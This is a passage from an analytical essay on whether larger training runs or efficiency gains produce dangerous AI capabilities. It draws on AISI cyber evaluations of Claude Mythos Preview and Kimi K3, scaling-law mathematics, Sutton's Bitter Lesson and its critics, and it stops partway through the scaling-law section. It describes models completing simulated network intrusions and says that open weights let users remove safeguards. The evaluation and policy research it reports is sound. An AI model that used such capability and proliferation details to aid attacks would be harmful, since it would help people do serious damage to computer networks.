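# Scale versus efficiency as sources of dangerous AI capabilities

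## The question and the terms it needs

Developers make AI models more capable by training larger models with more computation or by finding methods that get the same ability from less computation. Both approaches can produce abilities that could do serious harm, such as the ability to attack a computer network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step network attack to test models for this ability. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a large model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In July Kimi K3, a much cheaper model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber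 Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart.

This case raises two questions that may well have different answers. The first is whether more computation or better methods will first produce a dangerous capability. The second is which of these will bring an existing capability within reach of more people. The difference matters for policy. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that most rules for AI rest on a "Big Compute" picture, in which the dangerous models are few, expensive and hard to hide. If dangerous capabilities start in such models but soon appear in cheap ones, rules for the largest developers do little more than delay wider access.

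*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) connects the two questions with a simple economic model. It writes an AI model's performance as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on computation, fₕ converts dollars into arithmetic operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. A given level of performance then costs less, which the paper calls the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, which the paper calls the performance effect, and this helps the biggest spenders too. So if everyone can use the same improvements and performance has no ceiling, the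 biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first, and everyone else gets them later.

That argument identifies who gets there first but not why, because the biggest spender usually has good methods as well as a lot of hardware. To separate the two, one would have to ask whether the same methods would have worked with a tenth of the computation, or the same computation with methods two years older. They are hard to separate in the case of Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) quoted a leaked Anthropic draft that described a new tier of models, to which Mythos appears to belong, as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models", so size probably mattered. But AISI reported that a later version of the same model completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are few, but that improvement did not need a new model release.

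### Size, training and use

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training works through an enormous body of text and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. Three quantities describe the process. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, meaning the total arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb connects them:

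C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more. The rule leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, and it covers only this first stage of training.

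Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, makes a good worked example because it has a complication that is now common. It is a "mixture of experts": the model consists of many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, give it 1 trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Only active parameters do arithmetic, so N is 32 billion:

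C ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Someone who put in the total parameter count instead would get an answer about 31 times too high.

This stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had no further training. The usual measure of its quality is pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text that it has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the loss is L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, eᴸ. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Loss figures are comparable only when the test text and the units are the same. Good prediction is also good compression, since a predictable text takes fewer bits to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*,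 OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) regards progress on this one process as the key to understanding advances in AI, and most other techniques as ways of harnessing the result.

Developers then train the base model further, today largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices behind the successful ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Models with similar pretraining loss can therefore differ greatly in capability. A column on the Chinese site Sina by 极客慢生活 (2026), *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, relays figures that Anthropic published for OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score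 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower (better) loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

Reinforcement learning involves both scale and efficiency, so classifying its gains as one or the other is partly a matter of convention. It uses computation that counts towards a model's training compute, and a developer can scale it up. It is also a method that someone had to invent, and it draws abilities out of a base model that more text prediction might have produced only with much more compute, or not at all.

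Inference compute is the arithmetic a trained model does when it works on a task. Counted the same way, it is about 2N operations per token, where N again includes only active parameters. AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attack. For a model with Kimi K2's active size, that is roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a 400,000th of the compute used to pretrain it. Someone who already has the model can therefore make many attempts with a tiny fraction of the compute it took to train. More attempts and longer ones do help. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared the 100-million-token limit, and expected more progress beyond it.

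### Four meanings of "small"

When people worry about small or efficient models, they can mean any of four things:

- The model has few parameters, so it fits in the memory of a modest computer.
- It took little training compute, so more organisations could have built it.
- It costs little to run, so a user can afford long tasks and repeated attempts.
- Anyone can download its parameters, which makes it an open-weight model.

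The last of these belongs on the list because it also widens access, although it has nothing to do with size. In one respect it widens access more drastically than the others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once the parameters are public, users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw the model. Kembery likewise treats small models and open-weight models as separate routes to proliferation, and defines "small" only relative to the alternatives. A model is small if rules aimed at the biggest developers would miss it and if far more people can afford to train, run and adapt it. By that standard, an unchanged model can become small as the largest models grow.

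Whether Kimi K2 is a "small model" depends on which of the four one has in mind. It has a trillion parameters, which even at one byte each would fill a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Its pretraining compute was modest, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a ceiling about thirty times the Kimi figure, according to company statements relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The comparison is rough because Anthropic's total includes reinforcement learning and the Kimi figure does not. For each token, Kimi K2 does only the arithmetic of a 32-billion-parameter model, which keeps running costs down. Moonshot also published the parameters.

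Kimi K3, the cheaper model in the simulated attack, is even larger. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. "Cheaper" here refers to the price of using the model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, lists its successor at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3, which implies about $3 and $15 for K3. Anthropic described a price of $10 and $50 for a later Mythos model as less than half that of Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview was more than six times as expensive per token as Kimi K3. Prices are an imperfect guide to cost because they include the company's margin and because some models need more tokens than others for the same job.

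Being downloadable also doesn't make a model cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. It cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The cost differed by a factor of almost 40 between the two open models, but by a factor of less than 2 between GLM-5.2 and the closed models.

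### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm or substantially help someone cause it. Evaluators have more or less converged on a handful of areas, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers all of the main ones:

- Cyberattack: finding weaknesses in software, exploiting them, and chaining the steps into a complete intrusion.
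- Biology and chemistry: knowledge and practical laboratory help that could also serve someone making a weapon.
- Persuasion: changing what people believe, for instance about politics.
- Autonomy: carrying out long tasks without human guidance, including the steps a model would need to copy itself onto other computers.
- AI research: doing the work of AI developers, which could speed up progress in every other area.

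The methods vary with the area. Some tests are sets of questions or puzzles that a computer can mark. Others let the model act in a simulated environment, as in the network attack. In uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. These studies come closest to what researchers want to know, which is how much a model helps someone who means harm.

Much of the evidence on scale and efficiency comes from pretraining loss or from general benchmarks that mix mathematics, programming, science questions and other work, rather than from these tests. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a numerical measure such as loss that tends to improve smoothly, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the real world, which may appear abruptly. General scores are a rough guide to danger, because a model that reasons and programs better will usually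 be better at hacking too.

In July 2026 Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than its general benchmark scores suggested. It came close behind the best American models on many general benchmarks. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was widest at the last stage, where an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached this stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20.

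Developers can also deliberately reduce a dangerous capability while raising general ability. In October, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from the same base model with much more reinforcement learning, and it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used general index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Before the release, Moonshot cut hacking data from the training material (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The score on the company's own exploit test fell from 90.5% to 81.0% (*Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*). Filtering the data did reduce the skill, but most of it remained, so filtering looks like a weak safeguard here.

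Direct tests have problems too. When a model stalls halfway through a simulated attack, AISI cannot always tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the more general ability to keep a long plan going. The simulated company network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a route to the end. Completing the attack indicates that a model can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone has given it access, but AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended one.

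## Sutton's bitter lesson and its critics

The best-known case for computation over clever design is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning. His main conclusion from 70 years of AI research was that general methods that take advantage of computation have ended up far ahead of methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. Many people cite the essay as an argument for ever larger models. But Sutton did not compare large models with small ones, so the essay's implications for dangerous capabilities are not obvious.

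### How the argument runs

Sutton's argument starts from the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He describes this as a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers nevertheless tend to plan as if the computation they have were fixed, and then the obvious way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge of the task. This works at first, but the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge often makes the system too complicated to make good use of more computation. Meanwhile, over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, computation gets much cheaper, and a method that can make use of it overtakes the one that relies on built-in knowledge.

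Sutton says that two kinds of method, search and learning, seem able to use any amount of computation. In search, a program works through possible actions and their consequences before choosing one. In learning, it adjusts itself in response to data or its own successes and failures. With a thousand times more computation, a search can look further ahead and a learner can train for longer, but a list of handwritten rules stays the same.

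A hypothetical example shows how this overtaking works. Suppose a knowledge-based chess program starts 500 rating points ahead of a search-based one, and each tenfold increase in computation adds 100 points to the knowledge-based program's rating and 240 to the search-based program's. The gap shrinks by 140 points each time, so it closes after about 3.6 tenfold increases, or at roughly 3,700 times the original computation. If the price of computation halves every 18 months, a fixed budget will buy that much after about 18 years, but a developer who can spend 3,700 times as much can buy it immediately.

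For most of those 18 years, the knowledge-based program is better. The science writer Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, complains that Sutton's claim about what is "ultimately" most effective could refer to 5 years or to 100. Anyone trying to predict which approach will be the first to produce a dangerous capability needs to know that timescale.

### What beat what

Sutton's first case is chess, where most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching very deeply on special hardware, examining about 200 million positions a second at its peak. But Nielsen points out that it also judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of them from expert knowledge. One feature, which mattered a great deal in the second game of the match, gave a rook about half the usual credit for controlling a file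 when a friendly pawn blocked it but had a chance to capture an enemy pawn. He calls Deep Blue a hybrid, and guesses that a pure learning system would have lost to it in 1997. General methods won a cleaner victory two decades later, when DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules alone and learned by playing against itself.

In Go, programmers at first tried to avoid search because the possibilities multiply so fast. After each player has moved once, there can be over 130,000 positions, against 400 in chess, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). Sutton argues that all the effort put into human knowledge of Go proved irrelevant, or worse, once someone applied search effectively at scale. But searching effectively required a new general method as well as far more hardware. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search,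 which samples continuations instead of examining them all, and Go programs improved significantly. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with networks that had learned to judge positions, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of all time. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power.

In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique for inferring the most likely sequence of hidden causes behind a signal, and did much more computation. According to Sutton, the statistical methods won, and deep learning later continued in the same direction. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of the statistical approach, joked that his speech recogniser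 got better every time he fired a linguist, a remark Anna Rogers (2026) quotes in a talk on the lesson.

Computer vision researchers used to specify what a program should look for, such as edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of distinctive points in an image). Neural networks that learn their own features replaced this approach. The turning point was AlexNet, a network entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of images, an improvement of more than 10 percentage points on earlier models. Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, attribute AlexNet's success to a combination of a huge labelled dataset, better network design and the computing power of graphics chips.

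### Tests on the research record

Sutton's four victories are a small sample that he chose himself. Thompson and colleagues collected more systematic data on how the strength of game programs rose with computing power. They measured strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player 200 points ahead is expected to take about three-quarters of the points in a match. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points across 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and with 246 more across 104 Go results since 1990. Computing power statistically accounted for 88% of the variation in strength in chess and 49% in Go.

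The chess figure probably overstates hardware's contribution. Computing power is the only explanatory variable, and programs improved over the same decades as computers did, so the 88% includes any software advances that coincided with faster hardware. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by noting that engineers in these fields have shown experimentally that more computing improves results. That is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement it caused.

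Running a modern program on old hardware better separates the effects of scale and efficiency. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a set of chess experiments from 2020, estimates that Stockfish, a leading chess program, would reach Kasparov's level on a 486 personal computer from 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives Stockfish 8 a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with the computation of an ordinary 1997 PC. It estimates that better algorithms reduced the computation needed by two to three orders of magnitude. Beating Kasparov in 1997 took a supercomputer, but a home computer would have been enough with later algorithms. Scale produced the ability first, and efficiency later made it possible on ordinary computers. Faster computers may well have helped people find the better algorithms, too.

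In the same experiments, chess programs that rely on neural networks lost more strength on slow machines than classical programs did. That fits Sutton's logic, since methods that gain the most from extra computation should also lose the most without it.

Progress has sometimes come more from better methods than from faster machines. Nielsen's example is integer factorization, the problem of finding which whole numbers multiply to give a large one. He judges that human mathematical understanding has contributed far more there than Moore's law. Much of the encryption in use depends on this problem being hard, so the example is relevant to cyberattacks.

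Yousefi and Collins tested the lesson by having three language models score 200 abstracts a year from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, from 2005 to 2024. The scores covered five aspects of the lesson, such as whether a method learns from data and whether it improves with more computation. In many years, especially after 2011, papers with higher scores received more citations. The overall score explained less than 5% of the variation in citations in most years and over 15% in some later ones. But from 2016 to 2021, papers that scored higher for favouring search over hand-written heuristics tended to receive fewer citations, with the other scores held constant. The study is weak evidence about the lesson itself, though better evidence that the field's taste changed. Citations measure what other researchers noticed, and the scoring models may have been trained on text showing which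 papers became famous.

### Is efficiency research the wrong kind of cleverness?

Sutton favors general methods over built-in human knowledge. By that standard, a small model trained by a general method is preferable to a huge program full of handwritten rules. To classify a technique that saves computation, it helps to ask whether it contains someone's beliefs about the task and whether it remains useful as computation grows.

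Better optimisers are clearly compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson. An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's parameters at each step of training. It contains nothing specific to chess or language, and a better one lets a model learn more from the same amount of computation. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. His current work includes an algorithm that learns a separate step size for every parameter, so that new training does less damage to what a network has already learned.

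Architecture is harder to classify as either human knowledge or a general method. A convolutional network, long the standard design in vision, applies the same small filters across the whole image. This builds in human knowledge about images, namely that objects look much the same wherever they appear. Sutton accepts this in his essay, remarking that modern networks use "only" convolution and certain invariances. Some such structure seems unavoidable. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists conditions that have to hold before scaling works: an objective that a model can't easily exhaust, data with ever rarer and harder patterns that it can still learn, and an architecture able to express whatever process produced the data. If that is right, finding a good architecture is part of what makes computation useful. Some architectures also save a larger share of the computation as training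 runs grow, as one would want from a general method.

In distillation, a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. The technique is general because it needs no hand-written rules. But the stronger model usually used far more computation to acquire its knowledge, so a distilled model's success is poor evidence that the computation was unnecessary. Distillation mainly helps spread existing capabilities. Quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits, requires no knowledge of the task, and the memory it saves can hold a larger model.

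The cleverness Sutton warned about is easier to find in the choice of training data. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rogers describes how developers select training text to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now supply hundreds of examples in place of each pattern. By Sutton's logic, the gains should eventually level off. A small model that scores well because of this selection may also be less capable than it looks.

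Cheaper computation is an efficiency gain. In the terms of Pilz and colleagues' economic model, Sutton's argument relies on growth in operations per dollar, while better training methods raise performance per operation. For a developer with a fixed budget, a tenfold gain in either has much the same effect if the method can make use of more computation. The essay therefore partly supports both scale and efficiency as sources of capability. Sutton favours methods that keep improving with scale, but the falling prices he relies on also let more developers reproduce older results.

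### Where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), where he argued that general methods only move human ingenuity somewhere else. People design the convolutional network so that it needn't learn from scratch that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Without this design, he thought, learning would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the training regime and collect and label the images. One network trained for self-driving cars misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45-mph speed limit sign. Brooks wrote that no person would make this mistake, because stop signs are red, but the network had not learned to recognise colours reliably. He argued that fixing this with a giant labelled dataset builds in knowledge just as surely as programming it would.

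Brooks is right that the work moves, but where it moves matters. A rule about stop signs helps only with stop signs, whereas a better architecture or training method can help with many tasks. Such general improvements can also produce dangerous capabilities that the developer did not set out to teach, such as hacking, although Kimi K3's weak results on exploits suggest that they don't improve all skills equally.

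He also complained that individuals and even large university departments could no longer afford to train many of the biggest networks, and that chips were improving more slowly. Some computer architects reported that the doubling time for a single chip's computing power was stretching from one year to twenty. If prices followed that pattern, the 18-year wait in the invented chess example would become more than two centuries. Developers can avoid such a wait by spending more. Thompson and colleagues found that system designers in the fields they studied had paid heavily to increase computing power faster than the hardware improved, and warned that if chips stop getting cheaper, exponentially more computation will cost exponentially more money.

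This objection doesn't affect Sutton's claim about which methods use computation best, but it weakens his assumption that massively more computation inevitably becomes available. If progress depends more on larger budgets and less on falling prices, new capabilities will appear among a few rich developers and take longer to reach anyone else, unless better methods compensate for the slower fall in prices.

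Brooks concluded that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy. He contrasted the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car needed for computation with the 20 watts of a human brain. Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, now hopes to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on the same 20 watts. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, concedes that this is impossible with current technology, because holding the parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. He thinks it could work in five to ten years.

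### When data runs short

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought that Sutton had left out data. At the time he was also working on compression and quantization at the chip company Qualcomm, according to the podcast TWIML AI. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, quotes his reply, which begins from the bias–variance tradeoff. When a method predicts a number and the error is squared,

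expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off a method's predictions are on average across all the training sets it might have received. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. Noise is the part of the data that no method could predict. Strong built-in assumptions, such as laws of physics, keep variance low but add bias to the extent that they are false. More data also lowers variance, so the assumptions become less useful as data accumulates. Welling argued that human knowledge has to fill the gaps where data is scarce, and gave self-driving cars as an example.

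Welling's point helps explain why games suit Sutton's argument so well. A chess program can generate as many games as needed by playing against itself, and the rules determine who won, so computation turns directly into data. Nobody can generate real traffic data for driving this way. Among dangerous capabilities, hacking is closer to chess, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test machine worked. Practical laboratory biology is closer to driving. Extra computation should therefore improve hacking skill more readily than laboratory skill, although a model can still learn a lot of biology from text.

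The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Researchers at Brown University (2026) accept that the lesson has held in computer vision, but note that models of three-dimensional data learn from surprisingly few examples. TRELLIS, which generates 3D objects, was trained on fewer than a million of them, and 150,000 scans are enough to train a general model of CT images. The researchers say this observation still needs proper measurement.

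Brooks had raised the related problem that people learn from a handful of examples, while a network may need millions. *Headroom for AI development* puts the gap at four orders of magnitude for a model in Microsoft's Phi series of small models. That model had trained on 10 trillion tokens and was still generally weaker than GPT-4. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so a method that let a model of the same size learn as much from a hundredth of the text would cut its training compute a hundredfold. Such a method would satisfy both Sutton and Welling if it also kept improving with scale.

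### Do language models follow the lesson?

Sutton doubts that language models are a clear success for the bitter lesson, though they look like its greatest one. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that they use massive computation but said they also put in a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo after dropping human knowledge of the game. That would be another instance of the lesson, with language models as the method overtaken. By 2026 he was calling them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

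Others share the doubt for different reasons. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants models to predict a compressed, abstract version of their data instead of every word or pixel. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his hope that such models will learn more effectively than any scaled-up language model. Rogers thinks that Sutton's warning applies to researchers' knowledge but leaves a large exception for the knowledge in training text. In her view, language models work because of the scale of human data as well as computation. She thinks they can't escape their dependence on that data because human knowledge is a large part of what they model.

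The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested a way to combine the two. Human text gives a model a reasonable starting point, so it gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and then scaled up, but in practice this had always turned out badly because they got locked into the human-knowledge approach. So far the evidence favours Patel, since Kimi K3.1 Pro improved greatly on its predecessor through more reinforcement learning on the same base model. Sutton does allow that mathematics differs from the physical world, because a program can work out the consequences of mathematical steps but has to learn those of physical actions.

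Developers have responded to the limited supply of human text partly by training on synthetic data, which is text that models or other programs generate. Sutton calls this "a big mistake". He argues that any simulation is tiny beside the real world and that none can supply data on what is going on in other people's minds. Javed adds that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* (2026) reports evidence on both sides. One group found that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output, and another found that this doesn't happen if the synthetic text is added to human text instead of replacing it. Microsoft used about 400 billion synthetic tokens to train Phi-4. Sutton's objection is weakest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It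 should therefore apply more to persuasion and laboratory work than to hacking, where a language model, Mythos Preview, has already completed a simulated network attack.

Patel also asked what becomes of the lesson once AI systems can do AI research. Relying on computation works better than relying on human ingenuity partly because the supply of researchers grows so slowly. If a developer could run millions of artificial researchers, ingenuity would grow with computation, and hand-crafted solutions might become worthwhile again. Sutton was unconvinced, and asked why anyone would bring in other agents' expertise when learning from experience had worked so well. But he called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. If Patel is right, the developers with the most computation will also find the most efficient methods, and it will be even harder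 to tell whether scale or efficiency produced a given capability.

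## How larger training runs make models more capable

Sutton did not estimate how much a given amount of extra computation improves a model's abilities. For language models, researchers have measured this with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's pretraining loss from its size, training data and training compute. Loss falls very regularly as these increase, but it is much harder to predict how that fall will affect performance on a task such as breaking into a network.

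### Two scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss followed power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. With plenty of text, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, for tiny models and large ones alike. Ten times the compute, spent in the best way, cut the loss by about 11%. Even a 40-fold change in the ratio of a model's width to its depth had little effect. This was strong evidence for scale as a source of capability, at least among variations on the transformer, the standard design for language models.

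The same team advised developers with ten times as much compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. The large models of the next two years fitted that pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, which in practice meant about 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to a model's parameters smaller as training nears its end. The earlier team had used one schedule for every run and judged short runs by readings taken partway through long ones, which understated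 how well a short run would do with a schedule matched to its length. It had also experimented mostly with much smaller models.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text, using about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The score rose from 65% to 76% in computer security and from 47% to 54% in virology. These are only exam questions, but this research on scale produced an efficiency gain, because the scores improved with almost no extra compute.

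### Two worked examples

The Chinchilla formula adds up three sources of loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what a person will write next is not fully predictable. The second term is how much the model's limited size adds to the loss, and the third is how much the limited amount of training text adds. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

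Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its loss should be about 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94. If a developer with ten times the compute divides the increase evenly, model size and training text each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the loss falls to 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86. This lowers perplexity from 6.9 to 6.5, which looks like a small improvement.

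In the second example, the developer keeps roughly Chinchilla's compute but trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The loss is 1.69 + 0.183 + 0.084 ≈ 1.96, only 0.02 higher than Chinchilla's. The model costs a tenth as much to run because it has a tenth of the parameters.

However, the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart and refitted the formula. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the predictions noticeably worse. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

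| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants | Running cost per token (Chinchilla = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.00 | 4 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.2 |
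| Small model, extra text | 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1.96 | 2.03 | 0.1 |

A little calculus shows why the correction matters. For a fixed compute budget C ≈ 6ND, one can replace D by C/6N and look for the size at which loss stops falling. The best split satisfies

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, making the model 1% larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1% more text. With the corrected constants, the two sides of this comparison are 0.028 for model size and 0.027 for text, so Chinchilla was almost perfectly balanced. With the published constants, they are 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean Chinchilla needed far more text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published formula implies a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, contradicting the 20 that DeepMind used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the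 best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is compute, so if α and β are nearly equal, about the same ratio is best at every scale.

### Small models trained on extra text

The correction raises the small model's penalty relative to Chinchilla to 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 that Chinchilla would gain from ten times the compute. A balanced model of about 30 billion parameters could reach the same loss of 2.03 with a sixth of the training compute. The small model therefore takes little compute to run, but a lot of compute to train for what it can do.

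This can still save compute overall. The 7-billion-parameter model uses about 45 billion fewer operations per token than the 30-billion one, so the savings exceed the extra training compute after roughly 12 trillion tokens of use. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated this trade-off in general, using the published constants. In one of their cases, a developer who wants the quality of a balanced 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use saves 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer.

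Developers often train models on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's 20. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for 257 base models. Among those that aren't mixtures of experts, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for models with 10 to 100 billion. When a model trained this way is open-weight, anyone who downloads it gets its low running cost without having paid for the training.

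It is less clear how much extra text can improve a small model. Under the corrected formula, a 7-billion-parameter model would have a loss of 2.00 even with unlimited text, so it could never match Chinchilla, but under the published formula the limit is 1.87, which is low enough to match it. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to look for such a limit. Their smallest, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and larger ones were still improving at the highest ratios tested. But formulas fitted to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimated how much the additional text would help. Since both Chinchilla fits rely on ordinary ratios, the real penalty for the 7-billion-parameter model may be larger than the table suggests.

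Huang and colleagues found a better fit by combining the two penalties differently:

L = E + [(A/N^α)^q + (B/D^β)^q]^(1/q)

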